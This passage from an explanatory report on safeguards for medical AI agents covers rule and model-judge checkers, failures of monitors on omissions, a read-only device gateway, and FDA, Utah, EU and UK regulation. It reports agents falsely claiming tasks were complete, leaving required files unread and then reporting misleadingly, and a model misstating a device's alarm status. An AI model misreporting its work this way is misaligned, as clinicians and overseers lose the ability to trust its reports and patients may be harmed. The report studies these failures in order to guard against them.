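The needless blocks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed correctly, because the agents could revise their entries and try again. But in one episode about a collapsed lung, the safeguards blocked a correct summary by the agent MiniMax M3 four times. The agent then filed a request for clarification and finished without saving the summary. The episode counts as free of high-severity errors, although the summary never reached the record. Such cases cannot explain most of the improvement, since task success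 did not fall overall. In a hospital, each needless block would take computing time or a person's time.

### What a rule can check

A rule can catch some errors by comparing an entry with facts the record system stores in a fixed form. Catching other errors requires a person or a model to interpret the documents.

| Question about a proposed entry | How the safeguards check it |
|---|---|
| Does the cited report belong to this patient and examination? | A rule compares identifiers |
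| Is it the current version? | A rule compares version numbers |
| Did the claimed telephone call or scan take place? | A rule looks for a documented event |
| Does the entry turn "possible" into "definite"? | The model checker compares the wording |
| Is the finding new, or was it there before? | The model checker reads the reports |
| Do the sources contradict each other? | The model checker compares them |
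| Is an important finding missing? | The model checker looks for omissions when the agent reports completion |

The most common high-severity errors were the kind that needs judgement. Unsupported certainty or false negation accounted for 30% of them, and unsupported claims that the task was complete for another 26%.

Rules look much more effective in another study. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used language models to write safety requirements for a medical-record agent. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 34 of the 57 that applied, and they implemented 23. Without this code, an agent based on GPT-5 violated at least one of the enforceable requirements in 23% of ordinary tasks, even though its instructions included them. With the code, it violated none, and its task success rose from 59% to 67%, possibly because the error messages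 showed the agent what to correct.

The violation rate fell to zero because Hong and colleagues counted only violations that their code could detect and block. The Charité scorer counted any statement that contradicted the radiologists' reference, including statements that complied with every rule. A set of rules can therefore work perfectly and still leave most clinical errors in place. Proving the rules correct would not change this. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) generates policy code for agents and proves it correct, but a language model still supplies the code's inputs, as in the mental-health filter.

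### Why judgement is hard to automate

Language models often lose the uncertainty in medical text. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three models to summarise or simplify clinical documents. Without specific instructions about uncertainty, the models kept its original level less than half the time and turned about two in five uncertain or negative statements into definite ones. A language model that checks an agent's entries could miss this change if it reads documents the same way.

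Omissions are even harder to detect, because the missing fact leaves no text to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. When the error was added or altered text, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Results improved when a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of notes with omissions, along with 6% of complete notes.

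In the Charité study, 55% of high-severity errors arose when the agent reported completion and the other 45% when it wrote the entry. Other research has also found such reports unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs and ended most of those runs with a misleading report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges can mistake a long, complex series of actions for success. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a person should confirm a task before the agent closes it, since more than half of the high-severity errors arose at that step.

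### Combining rules with model judges

Rules and model judges can complement each other because they tend to miss different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted 416 single faults in otherwise correct runs of medical-record agents and had a rule-based program and six model judges look for them. The table shows some of the results.

| Planted fault | Found by rules | Found by most judges |
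|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| All faults | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges found 97% of the faults. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 4% (0.29 × 0.13), so the combination did as well as independent checks would. The judges' failures overlapped much more with one another. The best single judge scored 0.81 at telling faulty runs from correct ones, and combining all six raised the score only to 0.85.

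The 97% is far better than the Charité result, probably because the errors were different. Ghafouri created each fault by altering a correct run, which usually left a mismatch between the agent's actions and the record. The Charité agents made their own errors, and a document often seemed to support those errors. It is also unclear how often the rules in Ghafouri's study would block correct work, since a run had to pass those rules to count as correct. False warnings from the judges could be common in practice. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

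### Misjudged documents and a stronger checker

The Charité agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, and this rate was the same in episodes that ended in a high-severity error and those that did not. The agents wrote 268 statements in these episodes that were high-severity errors, and 156 of them (58%) cited the misleading document as a source. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents misjudged the information rather than missing it. If so, making agents read more documents would do little to prevent these errors.

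The citations are the best evidence for this conclusion, but they do not explain 42% of the statements. Agents also made high-severity errors about as often when they had not opened the document (27 of 132 episodes) as when they had (135 of 642). Some scenarios were evidently difficult even without the false lead.

To test whether a stronger model checker would recognise more of the misleading information, the researchers replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. High-severity errors occurred in 18.2% of episodes with Sonnet and 16.1% with Gemma. The interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 4.3 points to an increase of 8.4. Including blocks made by the rules, there were 135 blocks with Sonnet as the checker and 240 with Gemma, and similar shares were justified (28% and 32%).

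Eminovic and colleagues infer that the remaining errors come from content that looks well supported rather than from a weak checker. That is plausible, but two agents with one run each are too few to rule out a useful improvement from a stronger checker. The researchers also validated the checker's instructions with Gemma and gave them to Sonnet unchanged. Different instructions might have made better use of the stronger model.

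### The limits of synthetic cases

These error rates can't predict how often an agent would be wrong in a hospital. The researchers planted misleading information in nearly half the variants, and a few difficult scenarios produced many of the errors. With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 scenarios, while all six agents made high-severity errors in three others. An easier or harder set of scenarios would have changed the averages.

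The comparison between safeguards is more reliable, because every agent faced the same scenarios at each level. But the size of the benefit also depends on which scenarios were selected. The rules would have looked better if more scenarios had involved reports from the wrong examination, and worse if more had involved conflicting diagnoses.

All the cases were in German and contained only text. The patient with the unexpected embolism had three documents, whereas a real patient may have hundreds. The same three radiologists revised the scenarios and set the reference standard, and no independent radiologist checked the scorer's assessments of the agents' work. A useful next step would be to run the agents on copies of past records, without write access to the live system, and have other radiologists review the proposed entries.

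### Keeping the model away from device commands

Guaranteeing that an agent will not take an action is easier if the software gives it no way to do so. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a gateway between language models and devices such as patient monitors and ventilators. An agent can read measurements and alarms through the gateway and propose a change of settings, but the gateway never sends a command to a device. It checks the proposal and returns a result marked as not executed, even if someone has approved the proposal.

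The property they tested is that, for every request *q* from an agent and every device *d*,

commands sent because of *q* = 0, and state of *d* after *q* = state of *d* before *q*.

The second part makes sense only in a controlled test, since a real patient's heart rate can change while the agent is reading it. Gerlach and Fischer read all twelve available resources and made seven tool requests, some of them invalid. They counted no attempted commands, and the simulated devices did not change. A search of the 17 program files that agents can reach also found no code for sending commands.

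These checks are not a formal proof, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the software or the computer it runs on. But the argument is much simpler than for the record agents because it does not depend on what the language model understands. Even a more capable or more confused model would have no command to send. The researchers tested the gateway only with simulated devices.

The property does not cover clinical judgement. The gateway accepted a proposal to set a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45% because the value was within the permitted range of 21% to 100% and the other checks passed. It did not check whether the patient needed that much oxygen. An agent can also misreport what it reads. In one test, a model wrote that no alarms were active but set the machine-readable alarm field to "true". Software that used only that field would have got the wrong status, although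 no device had changed.

Record agents cannot have the same guarantee, because their job is to write. A hospital could restrict them to writing drafts and have a doctor release each entry. The false statement about the embolism would then stay out of the record only if the doctor noticed that it came from the older scan.

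## What the FDA's 2026 discussion paper would ask for

Developers have little official advice on how to test learned safeguards in chatbots or agents. The FDA's 2014 pump guidance recommends a safety case, and its 2023 closed-loop guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. On 18 August 2026, the agency published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices built on models that generate text or other content. The FDA invited comments until 19 October. It states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

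Formal rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019 and its main guidance followed years later. Until then, decisions on individual devices set the precedents. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearances, describes one such decision in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the clearance of UpDoc in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, runs a deterministic protocol internally, and operates under a clinician's supervision.

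### Two measures of risk

The FDA's proposed framework places each function of a device on two axes, how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. The table applies them to a hypothetical chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and has an override for suspected emergencies.

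| Position | What the override might do |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Show the estimated chance that chest pain is a heart attack |
| Informational, action-directing | Tell the user to call an ambulance now |
| Action-taking, supervised | Prepare an ambulance request for a nurse to send |
| Action-taking, autonomous | Call the ambulance itself |

The second axis can matter more than the first. In one of the FDA's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both act autonomously. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, so the chatbot would need strong evidence even if it only provided information.

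A developer could not lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to the advice. The FDA is also considering whether to give functions for patients a higher ranking, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It would assess whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and become more directive.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The match is only partial because, although greater independence makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm, a system's position on the grid does not depend on how often emergencies occur. The same chatbot would have the same position in a skin-care app and a heart clinic, even though the clinic's patients would need its override far more often.

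### An examination for devices

A chatbot accepts almost any question, so the FDA thinks "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The agency instead proposes to assess competence roughly as medicine assesses doctors, with an examination followed by evidence from practice. The developer would test the finished device, including its instructions and filters, rather than the underlying model alone. Testing the whole device is sensible for overrides, since a single input filter nearly eliminated unsafe replies in the MedHarm tests.

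The FDA calls the examination "benchmarking." Innolitics lists ten elements, six of which directly concern overrides. The developer would use the elements that suit the device.

| Element | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Recognition and escalation | Whether the device escalates too little, too much or too late, and whether it reassures too readily |
| Scope | Whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation can draw it outside its role, and whether it refuses too much |
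| Calibration and deferral | Whether it shows false confidence when it should defer to a clinician |
| Robustness | Whether its behaviour changes with repetition, paraphrase or the order of information |
| Subgroups | Whether it works across dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic conduct | Whether an agent stays within safety limits, notices tool errors and waits for a person before an irreversible action |

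The other four elements cover clinical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. The first two elements in the table measure both missed demands and needless activations, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would fail. Developers would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. A language model could grade the answers if it met the same condition.

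The second part of the assessment is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods. A developer could run the device on past patients' data, or use shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Trained actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge the device's work on real cases. The most demanding method is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

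### Testing the emergency override

Suppose the chatbot's examination has 500 conversations about emergencies and 500 about minor complaints, and the chatbot escalates 490 of the emergencies and 15 of the minor complaints. The table compares these results with those expected from a million conversations after deployment, assuming that one in 1,000 concerns an emergency and both error rates stay the same.

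| | Examination | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missed emergencies | 10 (2%) | 20 |
| Minor complaints | 500 | 999,000 |
| Needless escalations | 15 (3%) | 29,970 |
| Share of escalations that are warranted | 97% | 3% |

The examination is a good way to estimate the two error rates and test whether a paraphrase defeats the override. But a pass mark for needless escalation means little without an estimate of how many people the device would send to hospital.

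A chatbot can also score well overall while missing every case of a dangerous condition. Suppose ten of the 500 emergencies are aortic dissections, tears in the body's main artery that can feel like an ordinary back strain. If the chatbot missed only those ten, it would still score 98% on emergencies. A separate score for each condition would reveal the problem, but ten cases are too few to show that the chatbot is safe. Even if it recognised all ten, its true miss rate for dissections could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence.

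To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 independent dissection cases without a miss. Doing this for 20 kinds of emergency would take 1,180 cases, or 5,980 if the limit were 1%. This is feasible because test writers can create as many cases of rare emergencies as they like. But they can't include an emergency that nobody thought of, and their invented patients may describe symptoms more clearly than real patients do.

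Shadow deployment would supply real descriptions but few emergencies. At the same rates, the developer would need about 2.95 million conversations to see 59 dissections. Someone would also have to find out what illness each user had, because the conversation alone may not reveal a missed dissection.

The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA is considering a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or clinicians' performance in ordinary practice. If the typical doctor would mistake a particular dissection for back strain, a chatbot that made the same mistake would match the typical doctor but would be wrong when compared with the final hospital diagnosis.

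The FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 50 may help someone who would have asked nobody, but it could harm someone who would have called an ambulance and accepts its reassurance instead. A fair comparison would have to include both kinds of user. The FDA also leaves it to commenters to say how many cases any of these studies should contain.

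### What a safety case would add

Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation under new names. She criticizes the FDA more strongly for not discussing how developers should write the requirements that determine the pass marks. For example, "Escalate emergencies" cannot be tested until someone decides which conditions count, how soon the chatbot must act and how many misses are acceptable.

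A safety case would divide the emergency override into claims and ask for evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence the FDA's proposals would supply | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The list of emergencies is complete | None directly, since test writers choose the cases | A hazard that nobody listed |
| The chatbot recognises each emergency | Escalation tests | Too few cases of rare conditions |
| It does so however the user describes it | Robustness and subgroup tests | Descriptions nobody tried |
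| The user understands the warning and acts on it | Actors or a prospective study | Actors are not ill or frightened |
| The override still works after an update | The same tests again | The developer may have tuned the chatbot to those tests |

The first claim needs a hazard analysis, perhaps by emergency doctors who review cases that others mistook for minor illness. A high score on the second claim cannot make up for a failure on the fourth, but averaging scores across an examination might allow that. Existing rules on quality systems and risk management would still apply, so the examination would not replace hazard analysis. But the FDA has not yet explained how the hazard analysis should determine what the examination covers.

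The safety case would not measure a learned override any better. The evidence for its second claim would be much the same test conversations, with the same shortage of dissection cases. Its advantage is that the developer would have to state this shortage and argue why the device is acceptable anyway.

### Monitoring in place of earlier evidence

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the developer monitored the device more closely afterwards. It describes three monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model. Innolitics strongly favours this approach. It argues that a pre-release study tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also expects sponsors to save time and money.

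The argument works well for common errors. At a rate of 3%, needless escalations would show up within the first few hundred conversations. Missed emergencies are harder to detect because a falsely reassured user leaves, and the developer may never hear what happened. Clinicians who reviewed 100 randomly chosen conversations a week would see about five emergencies a year and, at a 2% miss rate, one missed emergency roughly every ten years. They would do better to review conversations that mention warning signs such as chest pain, and to check later hospital records where patients allow it.

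Meanwhile, patients would bear the risk created by the uncertainty. If the evidence before release showed only that the miss rate was below 5%, up to 50 of the first 1,000 emergencies could go unrecognised, compared with up to 10 if it showed the rate was below 1%. Lenz notes that the FDA has previously offered, in guidance on questions about effectiveness, to accept data collected after release in place of evidence gathered before it, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

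The FDA also asks whether software agents could help with the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. A monitoring model might well misread the same conversations that the chatbot misreads, since different language models often make the same errors on difficult cases.

Updates to the underlying model are a particular problem when another company controls it. Innolitics proposes rerunning a test nightly to catch unannounced changes. That would quickly reveal a jump in unsafe replies like the one from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, but an update that made the chatbot miss one dissection in five would add only about two misses to the 500 emergencies. The developer would notice only by tracking each condition separately.

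The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer could describe the model's training data, safeguards, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications to the FDA. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The commitment to announce updates may be the most useful part for verifying an override, because device makers would know when their old test results no longer apply.

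The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Covington notes that some agents may not count as medical devices. This matters for agents like those in the Charité study, because a false entry in a record could delay treatment even if the agent never recommended a treatment.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is largely true of testing before release, since a hospital cannot inspect a model's training or run thousands of tests on every version. But only the hospital can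 observe how its own clinicians use the device, so it would still have to supply some of the evidence.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the views of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, healthcare systems and developers of foundation models. The Chamber supports the two axes as a guide to risk management and evidence, but not as a new way to classify devices. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place the same product differently. It also fears that a small difference in placement could bring a large difference in regulation, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

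The Chamber would also replace general "competency" with tests of particular tasks, including recognising when to escalate. This would suit the emergency override, because a good average across many medical skills is weak evidence that a system handles dissections well. The Chamber asks the FDA to weigh the harm from escalating unnecessarily and from failing to escalate.

It argues against treating functions for patients as riskier by default, and would instead judge risk by whether a qualified person reviews the output and how urgent the situation is. The emergency chatbot would still rank high by that test, since no qualified person reviews its reassurance before a patient decides to stay at home.

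Before the discussion paper appeared, manufacturers and clinicians disagreed over whether the FDA needed to change how it regulates generative AI. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways for the technology (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

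Innolitics notes that the FDA cites three academic papers for this approach, including a proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license clinical AI. Some of the criticism has come from lawyers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors in the United States, so it could be unclear whether the FDA or the states should regulate a device that resembles a practitioner.

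### Learning from the first patients in Utah

Utah is already collecting evidence from use. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

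If the physicians find no errors in 100 cases, the rule of three would support a claim that fewer than 3% of the system's decisions are wrong. With 500 cases, the limit would be 0.6%. These limits hold only if the cases are independent, the system does not change and the physicians notice every error. If they noticed only two-thirds of errors, the limits would be 4.5% and 0.9%.

Most of those patients would presumably have ordinary acne, so their cases would not test the override. Suppose one patient in 50 should not receive a prescription, perhaps because the rash is not acne or the drug is unsuitable.

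| Patients without an error | Limit on all wrong decisions | Expected demands on the override | Limit on failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10 | 26% |

After handling 500 cases without error, the system could still be giving prescriptions to a quarter of the patients it should refuse. A weekly sample of 25 patients would include one patient who should be refused every two weeks on average, so collecting the 299 needed to test a 1% limit on these errors would take more than 11 years. Reviewers could learn faster by adding test patients who should be refused or by choosing unusual cases for review.

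As a further safeguard, the pilot lets the system choose only from a short list of topical treatments. If ordinary code enforces the list, an engineer can verify that it works before the system treats its first patient, and the list limits the harm from many mistakes that the reviews would miss. On the FDA's axes, the system acts with great independence, but the likely consequences are fairly limited. The same schedule of reviews would be much harder to defend for a chatbot that handles chest pain, because from the 101st patient onwards an error could reach the patient before a doctor saw it.

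### Requirements in the EU and UK

The EU and UK already have binding rules for medical software, but they wrote few of them for generative models. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires risk management, clinical evaluation and monitoring after release, and an independent body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including duties on human oversight and accuracy. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

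In the UK, medical software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and stricter rules for monitoring devices once they are in use took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. England also has a standard for health software, DCB0129, which requires manufacturers to prepare a clinical safety case with a hazard log. The standard leaves manufacturers to justify how often a learned override may fail.
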